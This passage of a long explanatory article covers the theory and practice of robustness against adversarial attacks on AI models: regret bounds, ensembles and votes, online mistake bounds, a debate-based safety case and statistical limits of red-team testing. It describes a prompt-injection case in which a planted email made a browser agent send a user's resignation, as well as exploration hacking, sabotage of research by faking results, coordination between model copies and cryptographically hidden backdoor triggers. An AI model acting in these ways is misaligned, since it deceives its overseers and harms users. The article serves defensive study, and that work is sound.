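| 6 | Paper | Scissors | 1 |

After phase 6 the defender switches to rock and the lap begins again. The defender loses 3 per lap. Any fixed choice would also have lost 3, because the attacker plays each option twice, so the defender has no regret. The attacker has none either. Yet at any moment the defender is as exploitable as possible, since an attacker who knows its choice wins every game. The mixture of all the defenders in the lap loses only ½ on average, whatever the attacker does.

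This attacker plays a best response in only half the phases, but a modified form of the theorem still holds for an attacker with low regret. Step 2 then adds the attacker's average regret to the bound. Here both regrets are zero, so the mixture's exploitability is also zero.

Players who randomise can have the same problem. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) describes an earlier finding that when both sides use multiplicative weights, their strategies drift away from any equilibrium that uses every option and towards the edge of the strategy space. In rock-paper-scissors, a defender at the edge has dropped at least one option, and its average loss to a best response is at least two thirds. The paper shows that a broad class of low-regret methods keeps oscillating when players see each other's moves but not the probabilities behind them.

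If the attacker plays a best response in every round, steps 2 to 4 show that the exploitability of *P*ₜ, averaged over the run, is at most *R*. In the example with 1,000 strategies, fewer than one round in five can have an exploitability above 0.1, though the last round may be one of them. But each *P*ₜ in that example is a mixture of up to 1,000 models, and the bound does not apply to a training run that stores one network per round.

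### Do neural networks meet the conditions?

The bound *v* + *R* assumes **exact best responses**, but real attackers usually miss the best attack. If they fall short of it by δ on average, the bound in step 2 becomes *v* + *R* + δ. This shortfall can be large. In Pan's experiment on catastrophic overfitting, a developer who relied on a 3-step attack instead of a 10-step one would have underestimated the failure rate by more than 80 percentage points.

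If the attacks were exact, the developer could make a safety claim without knowing the regret, because by step 2 the average loss in the training log is an upper bound on the mixture's worst-case loss. The developer would need low regret only to show that no other defender could do much better.

Multiplicative weights guarantees low regret, but it keeps a separate weight for every strategy, which is impossible for networks. A small network with a million 16-bit parameters has 2^16,000,000 possible settings. Even if a computer could store that many weights, the bound on the regret *R* would not fall to 0.1 until after about 550 million rounds. Developers instead use gradient descent, which has no general regret guarantee when the loss is non-convex.

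Regret can also be large in practice. In the nine-round Go experiment, most new attackers learned to beat the current defender at the search level used in training, but the ninth defender beat all of them except the last. In hindsight, a single strategy would have won most of those games. A developer can get a lower bound on regret by finding one network that would have done better, but an upper bound would require finding the best possible network.

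**A fixed set of attacks.** When the available attacks change during a run, averaging over the whole run can be worse than keeping the latest model. Suppose an attack becomes available only after 90 per cent of the run. The earlier defenders fail against it 90 per cent of the time, and the later ones always stop it. The mixture of all the defenders then fails against it 81 per cent of the time, whereas the last checkpoint never does.

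The Go experiment looks more like this than like rock-paper-scissors. Its later attackers typically beat all the earlier defenders as well as the current one, so a mixture of the nine defenders would probably have lost to the ninth attacker more often than the ninth defender did. *No-Regret Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games* (2022) studies games whose payoffs change between rounds and proposes new performance measures for them. Its bounds match the best known results when the game stays fixed.

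**Deploying the mixture.** The guarantee applies to the whole mixture, so the developer has to store many models. A random sample of them may be enough. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks and the developer samples 1,000 of 10,000 checkpoints. Then, with 95 per cent probability, none of the attacks will make the sample fail more than 7 percentage points more often than the full mixture.

Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, avoid two of these problems by reversing the roles. They fix a list of *m* attacks and let the attacker run multiplicative weights over the list, which gives it low regret. In each round, the defender trains against the current weighted mix of attacks. If training always gets within a factor α of the lowest possible loss, the mixture of all the trained networks has a worst-case loss of at most

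α*τ* + √(2 ln *m* / *T*),

where *τ* is the worst-case loss of the best single network. This method needs no search for attacks and no weight for each possible network. The guarantee covers only the *m* attacks on the list, however, and α is unknown for neural networks. It can also be loose. With four attacks and 50 rounds, as in their image experiments, the second term is about 0.24 for losses between 0 and 1.

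### Averaging weights is not averaging strategies

A single network whose weights are the average of thousands of checkpoints may not behave like a mixture of those checkpoints. Consider a network that multiplies its input *x* by two weights, *a* and *b*, to output *abx*. It outputs *x* both when *a* = *b* = 1 and when *a* = *b* = −1, so a mixture of these two networks also always outputs *x*. Averaging their weights gives *a* = *b* = 0, and the resulting network always outputs 0.

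Chen and colleagues prove that a single averaged solution is safe when the loss is convex in whatever the developer averages. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the theorem does not cover averages of weights. Running averages of recent weights still helped in AdvGame and in Pan's experiments, probably because successive checkpoints were close together.

Averaging predictions is safer. Common losses such as cross-entropy, which penalises a network for giving the right answer a low probability, are convex in the prediction. An ensemble that averages its members' predicted probabilities therefore has a loss no higher than the members' average loss. Chen and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with four sets of four corruptions, such as added backgrounds and shrunken digits. After 50 rounds of their best method, the worst-case losses were:

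| Corruption set | Network drawn at random | Ensemble of all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 1.31 | 0.34 |
| Shrinking | 1.30 | 0.28 |
| Pixels | 1.25 | 0.19 |
| Mixed | 1.25 | 0.33 |

The ensemble did far better than the theorem guarantees, which suggests that the networks tended to make different mistakes. But the corruptions were fixed in advance, and nobody searched for images that would fool the ensemble as a whole.

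### What if the attacker sees the draw?

Freund and Schapire allow the attacker to know the probabilities in the mixture but not which model the developer has drawn. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that shows why this restriction matters.

Half the inputs belong to class A and are at 0 on a line. The other half belong to class B, with equal numbers at −1 and 1. The attacker can move each input by up to 1. One classifier assigns all points below −½ to class B, and the other assigns all points above ½ to class B. Each assigns its remaining points to class A.

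The attacker can make every answer wrong when either classifier is used alone. It moves the class A inputs to the side that the classifier assigns to B, and moves the class B inputs to 0. If a coin flip picks the classifier after the attacker has moved the inputs, the attack on class A fails half the time and the error rate falls to 75 per cent. If the attacker sees the result of the flip before moving the inputs, the error rate returns to 100 per cent.

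Meunier and colleagues prove that when both sides can randomise and losses are bounded, this kind of game always has approximate equilibria. The attacker then gains nothing from knowing the defender's probabilities in advance.

The gap can be much larger than 25 points. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) gives an example with *k* inputs and *k* classifiers, each wrong on a different input. With *k* = 100, the even mixture fails 1 per cent of the time on any input the attacker chooses. But an attacker who knows which classifier is in use can choose the input it gets wrong and succeed every time.

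A developer who draws one checkpoint and releases it gives the attacker this advantage. Drawing a new model for each conversation may also give it, because the attacker can send test prompts to identify the model before attacking it. Drawing a new model for every request hides which model will respond, but the attacker can keep trying. Against the even mixture in the jailbreak table, a single attempt succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds 97 per cent of the time.

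Replacing the mixture with one equally good deterministic model would avoid the random draw, but such a model may not exist, and finding one can be hard when it does. Chen and colleagues show that finding one is NP-hard in general, even with a perfect training procedure. Larsen and colleagues prove a similar result for classifiers that must do well on several data distributions at once, such as the same images under different attacks. Their proof uses distributions in which the same input has different correct labels. When the labels are consistent across distributions and the set of possible inputs is finite, Larsen and colleagues give an efficient method for turning the mixture into a single classifier.

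### Majority votes

A majority vote also removes the need to draw a model at random, since every model votes on every input. The vote is right whenever fewer than half the models are wrong. Suppose an attacker who cannot see the draw can fool the mixture at most 10 per cent of the time. Then at most 20 per cent of inputs have an altered version that fools half the models or more, so the vote fails on no more than that share, even against an attacker who knows every model.

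Freund and Schapire used this idea to explain boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. Multiplicative weights runs over the training examples and puts more weight on those the latest classifiers got wrong. In each round, a learner returns a classifier that does slightly better than chance on the weighted examples. With 50,000 examples and classifiers that are right 60 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right on every training example after about 540 rounds. No single round has to produce a good classifier, and the weights do not have to settle.

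For robust learning, a vote can succeed where no single model from the original class can be relied on. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves this using the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of classifiers is by the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning from random examples, if the VC dimension is finite, a learner can succeed by choosing any classifier in the class that fits enough data.

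Montasser and colleagues construct classes with a VC dimension of only 1 for which this fails under attack. The inputs are far enough apart that their allowed changes never overlap, and the correct label is the same everywhere. Each classifier is right almost everywhere but mislabels some points, each close to one of the inputs, and no two classifiers mislabel the same point. Some classifier is perfectly robust on the real data, because the points it mislabels are all close to inputs that never occur. The learner has seen only some of the inputs that do occur, so it cannot tell which one.

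For any number of training examples, Montasser and colleagues construct such a class on which every learner that must choose a single member can fail. With probability at least 1/7, the attacker can fool the chosen classifier on more than 1/8 of inputs. Yet a majority vote of any three different classifiers here is always right, because at most one of the three is wrong at any point. The vote is usually not a member of the original class, so theorists call this improper learning. Montasser and colleagues prove that improper learning succeeds for every class with a finite VC dimension, whatever changes the attacker makes.

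### How many models does the vote need?

The 2019 method took far too much computation to be practical. With *n* examples and a VC dimension of *d*, it called an oracle about *n*^*d* times. The oracle is a procedure that takes a training set and returns the classifier in the class with the lowest loss under the worst allowed changes. Adversarial training is a practical approximation to the oracle.

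Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020), in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, replaced the robust oracle with an ordinary, non-robust learner. Their algorithm adds every allowed version of each training example to the data and then uses boosting. With *n* training examples and *u* allowed versions of each, the number of calls to the learner grows roughly as (log *n* + log *u*)². They also prove that some problems need at least on the order of log *u* calls.

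For CIFAR-10 images under the usual limit, each of the 3,072 colour values can take up to 17 levels, so log₂ *u* is about 12,600 and its square is nearly 160 million. The algorithm would also have to do the impossible task of listing all the versions. Montasser and colleagues show that the dependence on *u* disappears if the algorithm has a learner that updates after each mistake and an attacker that always finds a mistake when there is one.

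In August 2026, Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved that a much simpler method works. Bagging trains each model on a different random resample of the data:

1. Choose a number *t* at random between *n*/4 and *n* − 1.
2. Draw *t* examples, with replacement, from the first *t* in the training set.
3. Call the robust oracle on this sample and store the classifier it returns.
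4. Repeat this about *d*\* times and take a majority vote.

Here *d*\* is the dual VC dimension, the size of the largest set of classifiers for which every possible pattern of votes occurs on some input. It can be as large as 2^(*d*+1) − 1, but it equals *d* for many natural classes, including linear classifiers. The table compares the three results, ignoring constants throughout and logarithms in the last column.

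| Result | Procedure called | Number of calls | Examples needed for robust error ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Robust oracle | *n*^*d* | *dd*\*/ε |
| 2020 | Ordinary learner | (log *n* + log *u*)² | *dd*\*²/ε |
| 2026 | Robust oracle | *d*\* | *d*/ε |

With *d* = 10 and 1,000 examples, the 2019 method needs about 10³⁰ calls. Bagging needs at most a constant times 2,047, and the calls can run in parallel. Its data requirement also lacks the factor *d*\*, which made the earlier requirement exponential in *d* for some classes. These figures apply when some classifier in the class is perfectly robust. Otherwise, the vote's error exceeds the best classifier's by an amount that shrinks roughly as √(*d*/*n*).

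Montasser also proves that the number of calls cannot be much lower in general. For some classes, a learner that makes at most *d*\* − 1 calls has at least a one in three chance of ending with a robust error above 20 per cent, however much data it has.

The bagging proof uses the same distinction as the examples with a hidden draw. For a typical input, any single change fools at most a small share of the classifiers that the oracle returns for different samples. Each classifier may still have some change that fools it, so an attacker who sees which classifier was drawn can succeed on a large share of inputs. To fool the vote, the attacker needs one change that fools at least half the classifiers.

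Checkpoints from a single adversarial run do not automatically have this property. Montasser's classifiers come from independent resamples, but checkpoints share most of their training history and may share a weakness, as the Go defenders did. The theorem also requires an exact robust oracle, so attacks that the training search misses remain a problem. The VC dimension of a modern network is usually at least comparable to its number of parameters. For a network with a million parameters trained on the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, *d*/*n* is around 20 or more, which is too large to give a meaningful bound on an error rate, since an error rate cannot exceed 1.

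## What does endless retraining guarantee?

A developer can keep the loop running after release, retraining the defender whenever someone finds a failure. This process has no finished model to certify, and no mixture of past models to deploy like the one in the theorem on averages. But online learning theory, which studies learners that predict, get feedback and update in every round, can put an upper limit on the number of mistakes or the total harm they do.

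### The halving algorithm

Suppose a defender has to decide whether each incoming request is an attack. The developer has a list of a million candidate rules and knows that one of them is right about every possible request, but not which one. The halving algorithm repeats three steps:

1. The defender takes a majority vote among the rules still on the list.
2. The developer finds out the right answer.
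3. The defender crosses off every rule that voted the wrong way.

Whenever the defender makes a mistake, at least half the remaining rules were wrong, so the list shrinks by at least half. After 19 mistakes, at most 1,000,000 / 2¹⁹ ≈ 1.9 rules remain, so only the right one is left. The defender therefore makes at most 19 mistakes, even if the attacker chooses every request and knows the whole list.

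The proof doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. An attacker could cause 18 in the first hour and the last one ten years later. Blum (2025), in *Online learning*, points out that it no longer makes sense to ask how much data the learner needs to converge, because the learner may keep seeing the same examples and learn nothing new. A long period without mistakes is therefore no evidence that the defender has finished learning. In this small problem, the developer could at least count the rules left on the list. If 200 remain, at most seven more mistakes are possible, but nobody can do the same count for the settings of a neural network.

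The developer must also notice the defender's mistakes. Blum shows that the bound still holds if the defender ignores every round it gets right. But if an attack succeeds and nobody notices, the list stays the same and the attacker can repeat the attack indefinitely.

### Attacks nobody has described

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) applies mistake bounds directly to attacks. In each round, the attacker takes an ordinary input, looks at the current defender and alters the input in any way the threat model permits. The defender doesn't know which alterations are permitted. It sees only the altered input and, after answering, the correct label.

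If the candidates include a perfect rule, one that withstands every permitted alteration, the total number of successful attacks on a patching loop is at most the learner's usual mistake bound. This guarantee covers even attacks that nobody has thought of.

The Littlestone dimension of a class of rules is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on even the best deterministic learner. For a finite list of rules, it is at most the base-2 logarithm of the list's length, but for some simple infinite classes it is infinite. For example, suppose each request has a danger score between 0 and 1, and each rule blocks everything above some cutoff. The attacker can always send a score between the highest known to be harmless and the lowest known to be harmful. Whichever way the defender classifies it, some cutoff that fits all the earlier correct labels makes the defender wrong. Yet this class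 has a VC dimension of only 1, so a learner could easily learn it from random examples.

The guarantee becomes much narrower if the developer stops updating and releases a fixed model. Suppose the mistake bound is 19 and the developer releases the first model to survive about 600 attacks in a row from one attacker. With 95 per cent probability, that attacker will succeed less than 1 per cent of the time against the released model. Finding such a model takes at most about 12,000 attacks. The guarantee holds only if the attacker keeps using the same method. Montasser and colleagues warn that a stronger attacker may do far better against the same model.

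### When every rule is sometimes wrong

If no rule is perfect, the halving algorithm eventually eliminates every rule. Blum describes three ways to continue. Suppose there are a million rules and a million requests, and the best rule is wrong 1,000 times.

| Method | Limit on mistakes |
|---|---|
| Restore the full list whenever it is empty | About 20,000 |
| Halve a rule's weight after each error and take a weighted vote | About 2,450 |
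| Pick a rule at random in proportion to its weight | About 1,235 on average |

The last figure assumes the attacker cannot see which rule the defender has drawn. Unlike the fixed cap of 19, these limits all grow with the number of mistakes the best rule makes. If the best rule keeps failing once in a thousand requests, the total rises for as long as the system runs.

A new kind of attack, such as a request hidden in a picture, may defeat every rule on the list. The defender then loses every time but has zero regret, because no rule on the list would have done better. To recover, the developer has to add new rules, which the old mistake bound does not cover.

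### The low-stakes argument

Mistake bounds count a trivial error and a disastrous one equally. In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed looking at settings in which a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, give the resulting bound. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, *k* the delay before retraining, measured here in decisions, and *T* the total number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, the system's total loss compared with an aligned system is at most of the order of

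ρ*k*√*T*.

When a new kind of input appears, the system may handle it badly until the developer retrains it. Each bad decision adds at most ρ to the total loss, and a longer delay allows more of them. The √*T* comes from the regret bounds of online learning. Since √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the average loss per decision falls towards zero. The developer has to correct the system after attacks appear but doesn't have to anticipate them.

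Suppose an automated agent makes 100 million decisions on refunds of up to $20 each, and the developer retrains it after every 100 decisions. If we take the unknown constant in the bound to be 1, the total loss is at most 20 × 100 × 10,000 = $20 million. The worst possible loss is $2 billion, so the bound rules out 99 per cent of it. If the developer instead retrains after every 10,000 decisions, the bound rises to $2 billion and no longer rules out any loss.

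Suppose the agent can also release the company's customer records, and one such mistake would cost $1 billion. With the original retraining schedule, the bound is a million times $1 billion. Even if the developer retrains after every decision, ρ*k*√*T* is never less than ρ, so the bound never rules out a single release of the records, which is the loss the company most needs to prevent.

The argument also depends on a √*T* regret bound, which is only a plausible expectation for neural networks, and on a perfect objective, which requires the developer to recognise harm after it has happened. Retraining will not correct an agent that does damage in thousands of small steps that nobody understands, even though each step is low-stakes.

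### Errors that cannot be undone

Average regret can be low even when disaster is nearly certain. Suppose each of *T* decisions has a 1/√*T* chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. As *T* grows, the risk per decision falls towards zero, but catastrophe becomes almost certain. With 100 decisions, the risk per decision is 10 per cent and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 38,000. With 10,000 decisions, the risk per decision is 1 per cent and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than 1 in 10⁴³.

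In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner that can ask a trusted mentor what to do. They require the learner's total chance of catastrophe to approach the mentor's. They prove that, in general, the learner must either keep asking at a steady rate or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could avoid it completely.

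With further assumptions, the learner can gradually become independent. The mentor's behaviour must belong to a class that is learnable in the ordinary online setting, and the mentor's action in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar situations. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose excess risk and rate of asking both fall to zero under these assumptions as the planned number of decisions grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this approach to settings where actions permanently change the environment. The learner acts alone when its situation is close to one the mentor has already handled, and otherwise asks for help.

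Attackers make the similarity assumption hard to satisfy. An attacker will try to make a harmful email look like a familiar, harmless one, so the developer needs a measure of similarity under which the two are still far apart.

### A safety case built on debate

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, sketch a safety case in which a developer could combine continued training with an equilibrium argument. A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The agent works for about 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The developer then resets the datacentre.

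The developer trains the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge decides which one to reward. In the protocol that Buhl and colleagues have in mind, a "prover" breaks its case into smaller claims and an "estimator" assigns a probability to each. A model that simulates human judgement acts as the judge. The safety case makes four claims:

| Claim | What it rests on |
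|---|---|
| 1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game. | Evidence that neither side could do much better with any other policy |
| 2. At any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a share ε′ of cases. | A proof about the game, and sufficiently accurate human judgement |
| 3. The error rate stays below a higher limit, ε, while the agent is in use. | Continued training |
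| 4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm at that error rate. | A low-stakes setting |

Claim 2 could be true even if training never converged, but the developer could then conclude nothing from it about the actual agent. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) later provided part of the proof for claim 2. It shows that, under certain conditions, answering correctly is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds. One condition is stability, which means that small changes in the estimated probabilities do not change the final answer. Like the Self-RedTeam theorem, this result describes equilibria without showing that training reaches one.

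Claim 1 is harder to support. If further training brings little improvement, the agent may have reached only a local equilibrium. It might also be exploration hacking, which means avoiding high-reward strategies so that training does not reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing the prover and training the estimator further against it. If the prover's reward hardly falls, the prover was probably not holding back. This test is a best-response search like those in PSRO, so it may miss a better response. Buhl and colleagues have no robust way to rule out exploration hacking and call this a major gap.

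They also extend the low-stakes bound to include the errors that remain at equilibrium:

ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*.

The second term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so continued training never removes it. In the refund example, suppose ε′ is 0.1 per cent. After 100 million decisions, the first term averages 20 cents per decision and the second 2 cents. After 10 billion, both average 2 cents, and from then on most of the bound comes from errors that the equilibrium permits.

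If claim 1 fails, the developer has no value for ε′, and there is no established error rate for claim 3 to preserve. Continued training can still correct the errors that debate catches, but the developer doesn't know how many debate misses. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and needs at least 20 bad ones to sabotage a paper. It would average five bad actions at an error rate of 0.5 per cent and 50 at 5 per cent, and the developer can't tell which rate is closer to the truth. The physical limits still help, because the agent has no outside connection and loses its working state at each reset.

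Even a known average may not be enough. At 0.5 per cent, the agent can take 500 bad actions over 100 runs, and it might take 20 of them in a single run. Buhl and colleagues therefore require that runs be unable to coordinate. They acknowledge that this may be hard to ensure, because copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

They do not consider the argument strong with current techniques. They also say that claims 3 and 4 fail in high-stakes settings, where a few errors can do great damage before any retraining. One of their ideas for such settings is to apply the debate and training to candidate actions before the agent carries any out.

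### Hardening the Atlas browser

OpenAI was already running a patching loop for a product in public use. Its Atlas browser, released in October 2025, included an agent that could read web pages, click and type on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company looked for attacks on this agent and responded to them:

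1. An attacking model, trained by reinforcement learning like the later GPT-Red, proposes a prompt injection.
2. A simulator shows how the agent would respond, including its reasoning, and the attacker revises the injection several times.
3. When the attacker finds a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it and strengthens the surrounding safeguards.
4. OpenAI releases the updated agent, and the search continues.

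In one attack, the model put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that after the update, the agent noticed the injection and asked the user what to do.

OpenAI says that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The halving algorithm's cap on mistakes holds only if one of the candidate rules is perfect, so a developer who expects that some attacks will always succeed cannot rely on it. The low-stakes bound also offers little reassurance for an agent that can send money or delete files, because ρ is large.

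Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* that OpenAI planned to close the browser on 9 August 2026 and move its agentic browsing into the ChatGPT desktop app. The move did not remove the risk, because an agent in the app can still visit websites and log into accounts.

### Does patching make attacks too expensive?

OpenAI argues that the loop makes attacks harder and more costly, even if it never stops them all. An attack that OpenAI finds in a simulator harms nobody. If a defender makes 19 mistakes before it learns the right rule and 15 of them happen in the simulator, at most four can affect real users. OpenAI also has advantages over outsiders, including large amounts of computing power and access to the agent's hidden reasoning. Its attacking model found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports.

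Faster patching can also deter attackers by reducing what each attack earns. Suppose an attack costs $10,000 to develop and brings in $50 per victim. It earns $50,000 if it reaches 1,000 victims before the patch, but only $5,000 if it reaches 100, which leaves the attacker with a loss. This works against criminals who need many victims, but much less against someone who wants one valuable target.

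OpenAI's account gives no figures for the resources an outside attacker would need, so it is unclear how much harder the loop has made attacks in practice. The Go experiments are a reason for caution, because the original attacker needed only a little extra training to beat the ninth defender at a low search level.

The main objection to relying on patches is that someone has to find each failure first. OpenAI calls finding attacks "a necessary prerequisite" for building robust defences. If an outsider finds an attack before OpenAI does, the first victims have no protection, and if nobody detects it, OpenAI has nothing to patch. Outsiders do sometimes find attacks first. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes one that external researchers reported in 2025. The attack was hidden in an email that looked like routine correspondence about staff restructuring,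 and it worked half the time in tests with one particular user request.

The Decoder also rejects OpenAI's comparison with scams. Scams exploit human weaknesses, and people can learn to recognise them, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in language models, which can't reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's. The Decoder argues that developers will find it hard to justify using agents for tasks such as banking until they fix this flaw. If The Decoder is right about the cause, each patch may remove one way of exploiting the flaw but leave the flaw in place, much as the Go defenders learned to stop each variation of the cyclic attack without learning the general rule.

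By March 2026, OpenAI was putting more emphasis on limiting the damage from attacks that succeed, which in the low-stakes argument means lowering ρ. It compares an agent to a customer-service worker who will inevitably be deceived by some customers, so the employer limits the refunds the worker can give. One safeguard, Safe Url, checks whether the agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. If so, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. The user's role resembles that of the mentor in Plaut and colleagues' model, although a user who approves every request without reading it provides little protection.

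Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, reports that an optional setting goes further, turning off live browsing, agent mode and deep research altogether. Users who choose it give up much of what makes an agent useful to close off routes an attacker could use to steal their data.

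## What can be inferred about attacks the loop never tried?

Retraining can fix only attacks that someone has found. To say anything about the others, a developer has to reason from failed attempts.

Two defenders can give identical answers to all 10,000 attacks a developer has tried, even though only one of them would stop the next attack. Their test records are the same, so the developer cannot tell from the record which defender they have. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) gives a minimal example, a program that returns 0 on every input except one number, on which it runs forever. Any finite list of test inputs may omit that number.

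*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) quantifies the problem by comparing a safe model with one that behaves identically except on rare triggers. Suppose the second model always fails on a trigger, and triggers make up one in 100,000 test inputs but half of the inputs after deployment. This could happen if a company tested a self-driving car mostly in dry weather and sold it to people in a snowy region. After 10,000 random tests, there is a 90 per cent chance that no trigger has come up. Srivastava's theorem implies that any method of estimating the failure rate after deployment from those tests will be wrong by at least 11 percentage points on average for one of the two models. Attackers make this worse, because anyone who knows a trigger can send it every time.

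Any claim about attacks the loop never tried needs an assumption that connects them to the attacks it did try. A developer could assume that new attacks come from the same distribution as the old ones, that the defender is simple, or that the attacker has limited means.

### Do the assumptions hold?

If future attacks come from the same distribution as the tests, ordinary statistics apply. That assumption is reasonable for a fixed attack program that keeps running the same way, but people who invent attacks have no reason to stay within the tested distribution. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a clean result on one distribution puts no limit on the failure rate under another. Kaur also compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another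 as to the queries. A comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

If a defender is simple, we can infer how it will handle inputs that nobody has sampled. For example, if a filter with a danger-score cutoff blocks a request scoring 0.6, it must also block every request with a higher score. Most software has no such regularity. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, recalls John Rushby's argument that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour is continuous, whereas a program can behave quite differently on neighbouring inputs.

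For a neural network, "simple" usually has to mean something weaker, such as having few possible settings. A rule that fails against more than a fraction ε of attacks has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^*n* of stopping all *n* independent attacks. If there are *N* possible rules, the probability that at least one rule this bad stops them all is at most *N*(1 − ε)^*n*. A developer who trains until the defender stops all *n* attacks can therefore be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about (ln *N* + 3)/*n*.

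With a million rules and 10,000 attacks, this bound is 0.17 per cent. A network with a million 16-bit parameters would need about 1.1 billion attacks to reach a bound of 1 per cent. Even then, the bound covers only new attacks from the same distribution. Simplicity helps here only because it lets us count the training attacks as evidence. Montasser and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody had proved that adversarial training generalises even to future attacks by the program used in training, and that common forms of it did not generalise this way for deep networks.

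Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, rely on a kind of smoothness instead. They define a network's variation as the largest distance an attack can create between the internal features of two versions of the same input, averaged over inputs. They prove that when the attacker gains new kinds of alteration, the expected loss rises by at most a constant times the variation under the enlarged set. The developer can't measure variation for unknown attacks, and the similar bound on output scores for image classifiers has the same problem. To use the result, the developer must also assume a limit on how fast variation can grow from the known attacks to the unknown ones.

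Limiting the attacker's queries helps if failures are hard to find. Suppose one input in a million causes a failure, and these inputs lie at random positions. Srivastava proves that a search with *m* queries then finds one with probability at most *m* in a million, even if it uses earlier results to choose each query. An attacker with 1,000 queries therefore has at most a one in a thousand chance of finding a failure.

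But real failures tend to follow patterns, as KataGo's did, so an attacker who knows one failure can often find others. An attacker may also know where to look. Srivastava shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain triggers that are easy to use for anyone with a secret key, while no efficient tester without the key can tell the model from a safe one. Experiments also don't usually establish how large a budget an attacker needs. The budgets measured in the Go experiments, for example, were only upper bounds.

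### The rule of three

The first of the three assumptions is the easiest to quantify. Suppose the developer freezes the defender and draws attacks independently from one fixed source, and a share *p* of the attacks from that source would succeed. The chance that *n* attacks in a row fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

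By the rule of three, a developer who sees no failures in 300 attempts can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. This means that if the true rate were higher, 300 attempts would produce no failures less than 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that the developer has a 95 per cent chance of being safe.

No attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were independent draws, the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.3 per cent.

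By the rule of three, a developer needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure to show that a failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. Even that rate may be too high if an attacker can keep trying. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) notes that systems capable of severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which would take about three billion attempts without a failure.

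Real tests are also seldom independent. If a benchmark has 500 prompts built from 20 templates, a model that resists one prompt will often resist the others from the same template. A standard correction, which Kaur recommends as a rough guide, divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 500 prompts count as about 147 independent ones. Whole tests can overlap too. The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case argues that eleven tests of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its situation, amount to about three distinct ones.

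### The chance of a new kind of failure

The rule of three treats all failures alike. A developer who has already found many failures may care more about the chance that the next attempt will reveal a new kind. The Good-Turing estimate of that chance is *f*₁/*n*, where *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in *n* attempts. If 40 kinds of failure each occurred exactly once in 10,000 attempts, the estimate is 0.4 per cent.

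To see why this works, suppose the developer sets aside one of the 10,000 attempts. That attempt shows a kind of failure absent from the other 9,999 exactly when its kind occurred only once in the full set, which is true of 40 attempts. The next attempt drawn from the same source should therefore have about a 0.4% chance of showing a new kind of failure.

A 0.4 per cent chance of a new kind could come from one undiscovered kind or a thousand very rare ones, so the estimate does not show how many remain. Böhme describes a companion formula from ecology, *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If there are ten of those, the formula gives about 80 undiscovered kinds. A related formula predicts that the developer would need about 13,900 more attempts to halve the chance of a new kind to 0.2 per cent.

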